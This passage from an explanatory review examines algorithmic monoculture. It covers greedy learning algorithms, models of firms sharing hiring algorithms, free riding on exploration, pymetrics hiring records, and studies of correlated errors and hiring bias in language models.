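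Bastani and colleagues also tested the greedy algorithm on medical data. It did as well as or better than the exploring algorithms on two data sets, of brain activity and eye movements, but got stuck making worse choices on a third, of fetal heart monitoring. On a fourth, it chose among low, medium and high doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and never gave anyone the high dose, which was best for very few patients. It still had the lowest regret, because the data ended before learning about the high dose could reduce regret overall. An algorithm can therefore have low total regret while always giving a small group the wrong treatment.

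*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in theory, slight variety in people's features can be enough for the greedy algorithm to learn. In its model, an adversary chooses the features to make learning as hard as possible, and a little random noise is then added to each one. If one linear formula covers all the options, as when an employer ranks applicants by a single score, the algorithm needs no initial data, because the data from each person it chooses improves the formula for everyone.

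If each option has its own formula, as with two drugs, the algorithm needs some initial results for each. The number needed doesn't depend on how many people the algorithm will serve, but it rises steeply as the variety among people shrinks. Halving the noise multiplies the number that the proof requires by about 4,000. The number actually needed may rise far less, but Kannan and colleagues also prove that it must at least roughly quadruple. With too few initial results, early errors can make the slightly worse of two options look better, and people may vary too little to reverse the ranking. The greedy algorithm then chooses the worse option nearly every time.

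*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy algorithm succeeds in the long run, for problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns, and finds that in those cases almost any reasonable algorithm would succeed too. An institution rarely knows in advance whether its problem is that easy, but it can check while it makes decisions. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts out greedy, monitors whether each option is getting enough varied cases, and explores only if one is not. In two sets of 1,000 simulations without the required variety, it switched to exploring in only 69 runs of the first set and 139 of the second, and it outperformed algorithms that always explore.

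### What disappears when one rule decides

The bail comparison works because judges disagree. If a court replaces them with a single automated rule, defendants with the same data get the same decision in every courtroom, and the comparison loses its instrument. The expert-agreement method becomes misleading. Every refusal under a single rule is unanimous, so the method would record a bad outcome for everyone the rule refuses, and the next model would learn the old rule's predictions as if they were observed outcomes. Institutions often automate to make their decisions consistent, but this removes variation they could have used to check whether those decisions were right, so they need deliberate randomness more than before.

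When a score only advises people, some of this disagreement remains. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were still lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and used the scores less over time. An institution that plans to automate fully should at least keep records of who decided each past case and how cases were assigned, since old disagreements remain informative until the population changes. Differences between lenders are a poor substitute because applicants choose where to apply.

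Randomization is often unnecessary for narrow questions, such as whether to move a cut-off slightly or whether an algorithm could improve on a strict judge. For people far below a cut-off whom every decision-maker refuses, the alternatives to randomization are extrapolation and expert opinion.

| Method | Main assumption | People it informs about | Cost to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | The institution sets and records the odds | Everyone with a chance above zero | Some borrowers default on loans they would not otherwise have had |
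| Lenient and strict decision-makers | Cases reach them as if at random, and they affect outcomes only through the decision | Mainly people they disagree about | None beyond the existing luck of the draw |
| Cut-off comparison | Risk changes smoothly with the score, and nobody manipulates scores | People near the cut-off | None added |
| Expert agreement | Experts who agree are right | People who almost always get the same decision | No new risk, but shared mistakes continue |
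| Expert estimates | Experts can judge outcomes they never see | The people whose cases they review | No new risk, but the model inherits the experts' errors |
| Greedy algorithm with varied cases | The model has the right form, and each option always looks best for a varied group | Everyone, if the conditions hold | No deliberate exploration, but some people may get the worse option indefinitely if they fail |

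## What happens in theory when many institutions share an algorithm

When many firms or lenders buy the same algorithm, their decisions differ less, much as a court's decisions vary less when one rule replaces its judges. Theorists have asked whether the institutions then choose worse people, whether more people are rejected by all of them, and whether the institutions learn less as a group. Most of the models are about hiring, and the answers depend heavily on the fact that each job goes to one person and each person takes one job.

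### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two staffs make errors independently of each other. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get identical lists. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

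A small example shows what can go wrong. Candidate A is worth 200 to whichever firm hires her, B is worth 100, and C is worth nothing. A staff ranking is correct 50% of the time and the vendor's ranking is correct 53% of the time. Otherwise, each is in random order. Nobody can tell which rankings are random.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, their two hires are worth a total of 300 when the ranking is correct and 200 on average when it is random, for an overall average of 253. If both rely on staff, both rankings are correct a quarter of the time (a total of 300) and both are random a quarter of the time (200 on average). In the other half of cases, one ranking is correct and the other is random, and the two hires are worth about 258 on average. This is above the midpoint of 250 because a firm that chooses second with a correct ranking can hire A if the other firm has overlooked her.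 The overall average with staff rankings is about 254, slightly more than with the vendor's better algorithm.

Each firm would still buy. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 127.1 | 126.2 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 129.5 | 126.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 126.5, less than the 127.1 each would have got if both had relied on their own staff. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. When a firm buys the algorithm after its rival, it gains 0.3 and the rival loses 3.0, because the rival no longer benefits from choosing with different information.

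In this example, the problem arises only if the algorithm is correct between about 52.6% and 54.2% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival had bought the algorithm would do better with its own staff, and above it, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm than using their staffs.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of staff accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is still better on average than the second. A firm that chooses second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on the shared list. The second condition is that the firm choosing second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate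 ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

These two conditions don't always hold. They hold for three candidates if the errors follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution, and for any number of candidates in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference to the firms. With 15 candidates and errors that have somewhat fatter tails than the normal distribution, the researchers found cases where a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

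The calculated losses are modest. In an example with three candidates and normal errors, the total value of the hires was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got a value of 0.551 when it could have had 0.552.

### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, ask how bad the outcome can get when every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly. The price of anarchy is the best total the firms could achieve divided by the worst total at which no firm gains by switching sources. They prove that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, so when no firm gains by switching, the firms together get at least half of the best possible total.

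The proof compares the selfish outcome with the best one. It divides the people hired in the best outcome into those whom firms choosing earlier in the selfish outcome would already have taken and those who would still be available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best total, the selfish outcome is worth at least half too, because it includes them. Otherwise, the second group accounts for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it uses in the best outcome and hire someone at least as good on average. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

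The bound requires that no hire has negative value. In the earlier model, a worker can cost more than they produce, and Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the total value could then go from positive to negative when both firms adopted the algorithm.

The rankings must also satisfy a condition called stochastic consistency. For any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, the better candidate must be at least as likely to get the higher place as the lower one, whatever the order of everyone else. Most standard models of random error meet this condition, but a ranking that systematically underrates some group may not. If a wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound rises from 2 to 5. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

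A guarantee of half is weak, and in the case that comes closest to it, the loss comes from firms sharing the wrong ranking. Suppose only two people in a huge pool are worth hiring. One vendor's ranking always puts the best person first and everyone else in random order. Another vendor's ranking always puts both valuable people near the top, so firms that all buy it hire both. But once every firm uses the first vendor, no firm gains by switching, and they almost always hire only one of the two. All the firms share a ranking in both outcomes, so the loss has little to do with reduced variety.

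### Many firms and many applicants

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) extend the comparison to a market with many firms. Each applicant has a true value, the same for all firms, but each firm sees only a score equal to that value plus an error. Under monoculture, an applicant's error is the same at every firm, while under polyculture it is independent across firms. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and each firm sets its cut-off to fill its jobs exactly.

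Suppose that true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that there are jobs for half the applicants, and that errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Alice's true value is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. If all firms share one score, the cut-off is 0.5. Alice gets a job unless her error is below −0.1, so she has a 60% chance and Bob has a 40% chance.

When 25 firms score applicants independently, each applicant has 25 tries, so the cut-off has to rise to about 0.96 to avoid too many successful applicants. Bob's score can never exceed 0.9, so he has no chance. Alice has a 14% chance of passing at any one firm and a 98% chance of passing at one or more. The average hire is worth almost 0.75, the most the firms could achieve with perfect information, compared with 0.67 under the shared score.

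This happens even though the firms learn nothing from one another. Whether someone gets a job depends on their best score, and with enough tries that score separates strong applicants from weak ones. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, polyculture comes arbitrarily close to hiring only the best people. This holds even if each firm's own evaluation is much noisier than the shared algorithm, although it may then take many more firms.

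Some applicants may prefer monoculture, because anyone who gets an offer under the shared score gets one from every firm and can take their first choice. Alice has a 60% chance of her favourite job under monoculture but only a 14% chance under polyculture, where she will probably have to settle for another firm. In her place, an applicant who cares most about having some job would choose polyculture, but one with a strong favourite might not.

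Polyculture also favors people who can apply widely. If Alice applied to only five of the 25 firms, her chance of a job would fall from 98% to about 53%, below the 60% she would have with a single application under monoculture. In the 2021–22 American college admissions cycle, applicants who submitted 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application system, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

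The case for polyculture depends on the errors having thin tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that the result reverses with long-tailed errors. If evaluators wildly overrate applicants often enough, then with many firms nearly every applicant's best score comes from such a mistake and reflects luck instead of ability. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a job approaches the same figure, as in a lottery. The dividing line is roughly the exponential distribution, where adding firms neither helps nor hurts much. A firm that averaged many scores for each applicant would still find the best people under most long-tailed errors, but hiring in the market depends on each applicant's highest score.

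Errors also have to be independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents, and developers often train different algorithms on overlapping data. In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, an applicant would have to apply to 25 employers to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

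### Pooling the evaluations

Even where polyculture does better, it does so because many separate evaluations contain more information than one, and a single algorithm could in principle use all of it. In what Hedden and Raghavan call ensemble monoculture, the firms pool their scores for each applicant, for example by averaging them, and all use the result. Averaging 25 independent scores cuts the typical error to a fifth.

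They tested this by simulating 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution, with errors half as widely spread as the values. Firms hired the best people on average under ensemble monoculture, with polyculture a close second and ordinary monoculture somewhat further behind. The order was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once. Ensemble monoculture did better than polyculture because every hiring decision drew on all the scores, whereas under polyculture each firm used only its own.

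It is harder to say who would build such an ensemble. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another reads their social media posts, a vendor combining the two would have to do both for everyone, and each may add little to the other. Including the judgement of human recruiters would mean asking all of them about every applicant, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge these problems. They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds new information can hire good people whom users of the shared algorithm overlook.

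### Interviews and jobs

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people refused by everyone who considered them. Sharing an algorithm affects this rate differently for interviews and for jobs. Suppose four equally good applicants apply to the same three firms, and each firm interviews one person. If the firms share a ranking, all three interview the same person, and 75% of the applicants get no interview. If each firm independently draws a name at random, each applicant has a (3/4)³, or about 42%, chance of getting no interview.

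Now suppose each firm fills one job and nobody can hold two. With a shared ranking, one firm hires the top applicant, the next hires the second, and the last hires the third, leaving one person without a job. The same number go without if each firm instead draws independently from whoever is left.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the claim that monoculture excludes more people than polyculture. They point out, as Peng and Garg also do, that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Polyculture leaves fewer people out only if each firm keeps the same cut-off under both systems, because there are then more jobs.

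The same applies to the earlier example of five lenders that each refuse three applicants in four. Independent rules left far fewer applicants without a loan than a shared rule did, but the lenders with independent rules also served about three times as many people. If the lenders had a fixed sum to lend and each borrower took one loan, those with the shared rule would have to lower their cut-off to lend it all. Hedden and Raghavan think lending roughly fits this pattern. It fits less closely than hiring does, though, because a lender that expects to lose money on the remaining applicants can put its money elsewhere.

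The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who has written several of the main papers on systemic exclusion, considers the interview more important. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, an applicant has a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Applicants whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would screen out fewer people.

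Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence even if it doesn't lead to a job, and that human consideration may have value in itself. But they doubt that passing a screen does much for someone who never hears about it and never gets an interview. They therefore compare systems by who gets the jobs and study the extreme case in which an algorithm makes the whole decision.

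That choice leaves out the chance an interview gives a firm to discover that a score was wrong. Part of the concern in Creel (2025), *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, is that the same person might meet the same model repeatedly and be wrongly rejected each time. If every firm screens her out with the same mistaken score, no interviewer can notice the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan agree that a shared ranking would exclude more people where several institutions can pick the same person, as when different juries give their best-actor award to one actor. Several firms can likewise interview the same person. Hedden and Raghavan's argument is therefore strong for jobs and college places, but it does not show that a shared screening algorithm leaves as many people with an interview as separate algorithms would.

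### The same people every year

A fixed number of jobs could still go to the same people every year. Suppose everyone in the 25-firm example reapplies every year. If each year's errors are new, Bob gets a job in about 40% of years under monoculture and never under polyculture, because polyculture is more reliable at picking the best applicants and passing over weaker ones. If the shared algorithm makes the same error about a person every year, four in ten people with Alice's ability never get a job under monoculture, while nearly all of them would under polyculture. Monoculture is most harmful to capable people whom the algorithm keeps misjudging.

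Hedden and Raghavan point out that a decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings should change over time. They also show that different algorithms can keep excluding the same person even when their rankings reverse. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire their top choices, A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is again without a job.

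How long the effects of a shared algorithm last may depend on the market around it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) models a freight market in which language models act for the shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The language models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but how long the effects of that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part.

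### Groups whose scores are more alike

A shared algorithm could also exclude a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan find no general theoretical answer to whether monoculture makes this more likely. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another last, a shared one will put the same group last at every firm, while different algorithms may put different groups last. If no available algorithm ranks a whole group last, at least one member of each group will always get a job under a shared algorithm. Different algorithms might leave a group with no jobs, because a person whom every firm ranks second can still go without one.

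In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022) find that one group of applicants can be at a disadvantage solely because colleges agree more closely about them than about another group, even if every college ranks both groups equally well. They call this difference in agreement differential correlation.

Suppose two colleges each set a cut-off that half of each group passes. In one group, an applicant's scores at the two colleges are independent, so 25% fail at both. In the other group, both colleges give an applicant the same score, so the 50% who fail at one also fail at the other and get no place. An auditor who checked each college separately would find identical pass rates for the two groups. Equal shares of both groups also get their first choice, but applicants from the first group have an independent second chance if they fail at one college.

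When colleges agree more about one group of applicants, fewer of its members get places, so the colleges lower their cut-offs to fill the seats, which helps the other groups. More applicants from every group then get their first choice, but a larger share of the group with the more similar scores ends up without a place. The researchers prove this for two colleges and, under symmetry assumptions, for more than two. The same pattern held more widely in their simulations.

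Differential correlation can arise without anyone intending it. If one group is more likely to submit scores from a standardized test, different colleges will rate each of its members more similarly. In Chile, a child gets priority at a school that a sibling attends, which makes the child's standing differ more between schools. In 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6% of others. A shared algorithm could have a similar effect if its data are more informative about one group than another.

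### Learning separately and together

Greedy decision-makers can give up on a good option after a few bad results. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, because a shared algorithm can spread that mistake to everyone.

In the basic model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Everyone starts with the results of the same few trials of each option and then chooses the one with the better record. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to k separate groups and see only their own group's earlier results. At the end, an observer combines all the records and checks whether the better option has the higher observed success rate.

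In the long run, every greedy group settles on one option. Suppose the starting trials leave a 20% chance that a group settles on the worse one. Under monoculture there is only one group, so the observer is wrong about 20% of the time. With five separate groups, the observer is wrong only if all five settle on the worse option, which happens about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If at least one group settles on each option, the observer eventually has enough data on both to tell which is better.

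Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, polyculture is less likely to fail in this way whatever the two success rates are. The advantage is usually smaller than in the example, because an unlucky set of starting trials misleads all the groups together. In simulations with 1,000 people, more groups meant fewer failures.

The theorem is about what an observer could learn, though, and the people in the groups don't see what the observer sees. Each of the five groups still has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option, just as the single group did. So on average, the same number of people end up with the worse option under either system until someone compares the records and tells the groups that chose wrong.

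Hiring forces firms to try more people, because they can't all hire the same favourite. To see whether this removes the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the remaining candidate they estimated to be best, and then all the firms saw how every hire had performed. Before the first round, each firm had five trial results for every candidate. Under monoculture all firms had the same five results, while under polyculture each firm had its own.

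Polyculture had lower regret for every number of firms tested, and an observer with all the data at the end misjudged fewer candidates under it. But with ten firms, polyculture began with 50 trial results per candidate and monoculture with only five. The two conditions therefore differed in how much information the firms started with, as well as in whether they shared an algorithm.

Ensemble monoculture gives a fairer comparison. When the firms pooled all their starting results and shared one set of estimates, their regret was much lower than under polyculture, and the observer misjudged about as many candidates. The benefit in this simulation therefore came from having more information, not from keeping it separate. The two-option model is better evidence for keeping learners apart, because everyone in it starts with the same trials.

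### Who pays for exploration

Pooling results creates a different problem, because an institution that can see what others have learned has less reason to explore. Suppose testing a neglected group with random loans would cost a lender 10,000, and the results would be worth 6,000 on average to each of five lenders. The test is worth 30,000 to the lenders together. But if all of them will see the results, a lender that runs the test alone loses 4,000, while one that waits for another to run it gains 6,000. Each lender would rather wait, so nobody runs the test. Economists call exploration with public results a public good, because others can benefit from it without paying.

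Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, measure how much regret a learner avoids by free riding. A learner alone has to keep testing the options that look worse, so its total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A free rider that watches such a learner can keep its total regret below a fixed amount, however many rounds there are. If the same option is best for everyone, the free rider doesn't need to see the results, because it can copy whatever the other learner chooses most often.

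Copying is harder when the best decision depends on the case, because the free rider needs to know both the other learners' circumstances and their results. A lender that sees only which applicants a rival approves could learn much less than one that also sees the applicants' data and repayments. Keeping results secret restores the incentive to explore, but each lender must then pay for its own test of the same group.

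Free riding doesn't have to stop exploration altogether. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, study players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and an uncertain one and see each other's results. Bolton and Harris had earlier found that players explore too little, although each has some reason to explore because a good result encourages the others to continue. In their model, players respond only to what everyone currently believes about the uncertain option. If players can also respond to each other's past behaviour, they can agree to stop exploring as soon as anyone shirks, so a player who shirks would lose everyone's results and not just its own.

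The threat works when evidence builds up gradually. If a single result can prove that the uncertain option is good, every player will want to use that option from then on, so nobody would carry out the threat. The players must also be able to see who is exploring, and rival lenders may not be able to. Even when people can see this, they may not all explore together. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which participants tended to take turns instead.

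A vendor that serves all the lenders is in a better position to experiment, because it sees everyone's results and can spread the cost by having each client make the same share of random loans. But each client would still prefer the vendor to experiment on somebody else's applicants. Hedden and Raghavan worry that a monoculture that explores may be infeasible because users want the option that looks best for them now. They note, though, that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn regularly show people results that look slightly worse in order to learn from the responses, and that competition has not forced these companies to stop.

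## Measured correlation between institutions' decisions

The theory does not establish how closely institutions' decisions agree in practice. The most direct evidence comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. In that time, 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through pymetrics for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. No earlier study had observed one vendor's algorithms across many employers.

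### One vendor's decisions

For each client, pymetrics used data from its online games to train a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's employees who already did the job from a random set of profiles in the pymetrics database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The researchers count the 42% of applications that pymetrics did not recommend as rejections, because the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for staff to read them all. They could not see employers' final decisions, and Hedden and Raghavan stress that being screened out is not the same as being jobless.

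Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to one position, so they provide no evidence about agreement between decisions.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers compared them with an independence baseline, the rate of universal rejection expected if the decisions were unrelated. For an applicant to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the chance that three different people, picked at random, would be rejected by X, Y and Z respectively, so it accounts for how selective each position is. If every position rejected 42% of its applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications (0.42⁴) and 0.02% for ten, or less than one person in 522. Actual rejection rates vary by position, so the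 exact figures differ, but the observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications.

These records probably exaggerate the correlation somewhat. People who find a job tend to stop applying, so those who reach ten applications are disproportionately people who kept being rejected.

A simulation avoids this problem. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, regardless of which jobs they had applied for, and produced results for 939 of them from 495 models. No applicant was rejected by all 495, and the least successful was recommended by 52. Because applicants would not apply for that many jobs, the researchers also drew smaller random sets from the models each applicant might plausibly have met. They counted a model as plausible if it and one of the applicant's own models had both assessed the same person, which gave an average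 of 145 models per applicant. The share of applicants rejected by every model in their set fell below 0.1% with 25 models, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

The models differed in which racial group they disadvantaged. Across all positions, they recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. US guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as a warning sign, and these averages pass that test. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% failed it for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Only 40% of applicants reported their race.

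### What the gap from independence proves

The pymetrics results are good evidence that the decisions were correlated, but much weaker evidence that applicants suffered from a shared mistake, because decisions also correlate when some applicants are better than others.

Suppose 15% of applicants are poorly suited to most jobs, and each firm rejects them 88% of the time and other applicants 34% of the time. The overall rejection rate is then 42%. Suppose also that the firms use unrelated methods, so that their errors about each applicant are independent. Then 10% of people who apply to four firms will be rejected by all of them, as will 4% of those who apply to ten. These are the rates in the pymetrics records. The example does not show that this happened, but it shows that the same figures could arise without shared errors.

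Another possible cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. An unlucky result then becomes an error shared across applications. This error comes from the data, so using different models would not remove it if they all used the same results. Pymetrics also scored some applicants more than once with the same model. It used 42 of its models at more than one company, although very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Repeated scoring by the same model may have been more common within companies, since there were 1,746 positions and only 555 models.

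Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked them, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Researchers could learn more from people who applied again after 330 days and had to replay the games. If their new results were very different from their old ones, chance on the day must have mattered a great deal.

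Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with data from a correspondence study by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and other key details as one applicant. The rate at which such an applicant heard back from nobody was close to the baseline. With four applications it was 29%, against a baseline of 33%, and with twenty it was 0.5%, against 0.4%. The team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be particular to cases where one vendor assesses everyone.

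The comparison can't support that conclusion. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so that any difference in callbacks would reflect traits such as race, gender and age. That removed most of the differences in ability that would lead independent employers to agree about real people. In the example above, this is like giving all applicants the same 42% chance of rejection, which makes the baseline correct by construction. The invented applicants also sought only entry-level jobs, while the pymetrics applicants sought jobs up to director level. About a quarter of the invented applications led to a callback, while pymetrics recommended more than half of its applicants. A fair test would have human recruiters at different firms assess the same real applicants as the algorithms.

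### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers that use different vendors may still get similar decisions if the vendors' products rely on similar language models. Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same errors, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and had mostly ten answers per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

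Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models that had neither in common. If that pattern continues, models' remaining errors will become more alike as the models improve. The newest models in the study date from late 2024, so the study doesn't measure how similar current models are.

The random-guessing baseline has the same weakness as the one in the pymetrics study, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Raghavan and Garg, who also co-wrote the earlier study, reanalysed both leaderboards in 2026 with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each answer choice and the ability of each language model. On the smaller leaderboard, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of language models agreed slightly less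 than expected. On the larger one, some excess remained, and it was related to the language models' origins, such as their developers and model families, rather than to subject matter.

But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture, because researchers have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed hardly correlated. The correlation appeared once other companies' models were added, because the same questions were not hard for all of them. The smaller leaderboard may cover too narrow a range of models to reveal what they share, so its lack of excess agreement may mean either that the models are independent or that they are all alike.

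Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of agreement can be explained as independent decisions if the analyst allows cases to differ in enough ways, so no baseline can show by itself whether decisions are independent. An analyst must first decide which kinds of agreement to treat as legitimate, and should check whether the result holds under several reasonable choices.

In a third part of their study, which is closer to hiring, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of these pairs by hand. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Some of this correlation probably comes from errors in the human ratings, since a person who rates a résumé too generously makes every model's rating look too low. The simulated job market in which 20% of applicants got no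 interview from twenty firms used these model ratings. All the firms had the same job description, so some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, found that their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the three amount to a single noisy source. But forecasting the same events can itself produce correlated errors. If an error is the gap between the forecast and what happened, two people who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without having learned anything from each other. The 0.77 would be more informative if compared with the same correlation for independent human forecasters.

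### Simulated hiring before and after post-training

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, investigate where agreement between language models comes from. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give useful answers. The researchers tested ten openly available models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral, before and after post-training.

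In each of 760 tests, a model read a job vacancy and two invented career profiles and chose which person to call back. The tests covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. The researchers made eight versions of each test by varying the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. They ran every version 20 times and counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called it back less than half the time.

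| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across the eight demographic groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |
| Variation in callbacks explained by fit with the job | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation in callbacks explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of profiles would be excluded. If all ten always agreed, about half would be, because one of the two people always loses. The post-trained models are between these extremes.

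Most of the increase seems to come from models agreeing about qualifications. After post-training, job fit explained more of the models' choices, and their agreement on matters other than demographic traits rose about four times as much as their agreement in demographic bias. Employers would welcome much of this, but post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. Because the researchers gave the same profile different ages, differences in skills or experience can't explain this gap.

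The models chose their answers by random sampling, at a temperature of 1, and still largely agreed. This shows that sampling does not remove a shared preference, but Bone and colleagues averaged 20 answers from each model, which cancels out most of the randomness. Their definition of exclusion also covers people who would often get at least one callback, such as someone with a 40% chance from each of ten models. If ten firms each used a different one of those models and ran it once, that person would have a 99% chance of at least one callback. Someone with a 5% chance at each firm would have only a 40% chance of at least one. How much protection sampling gives depends on how far below one half the callback rates are, which the 17.3% figure doesn't measure.

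The models were also fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because each had to run on a single graphics processor. Their input was short lists of job titles, skills and degrees instead of full résumés. Larger commercial models, which this study did not test, might agree more, given the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

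How employers phrase their prompts may also affect how often their decisions agree. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models, including leading commercial ones, on consequential predictions with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar but that different prompts produced some variety. Two employers using the same model may therefore disagree about more applicants if they write their own prompts than if a vendor supplies both with the same one.

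### Commercial AI services and medical images

*Picking on the Same Person*, an earlier paper by several of the pymetrics researchers, looked for the same pattern in standard fairness data sets. Models trained on the same data reliably produced more similar outcomes, while results for models built on the same foundation model were mixed.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested commercial services that recognize speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, comparing three companies' services on each of eleven data sets. On one set of spoken digits, the services from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates between 22% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Shared failures were more common on all eleven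 data sets than they would be if the services' errors were independent.

Improvements to one service rarely helped the people whom all the services failed. Between 2020 and 2022, the other two services also failed on 27% of the cases an improving service could have corrected, but on only about 10% of those it did correct. When Amazon improved its service on one set of Chinese restaurant reviews, it corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both competitors had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that they also got wrong.

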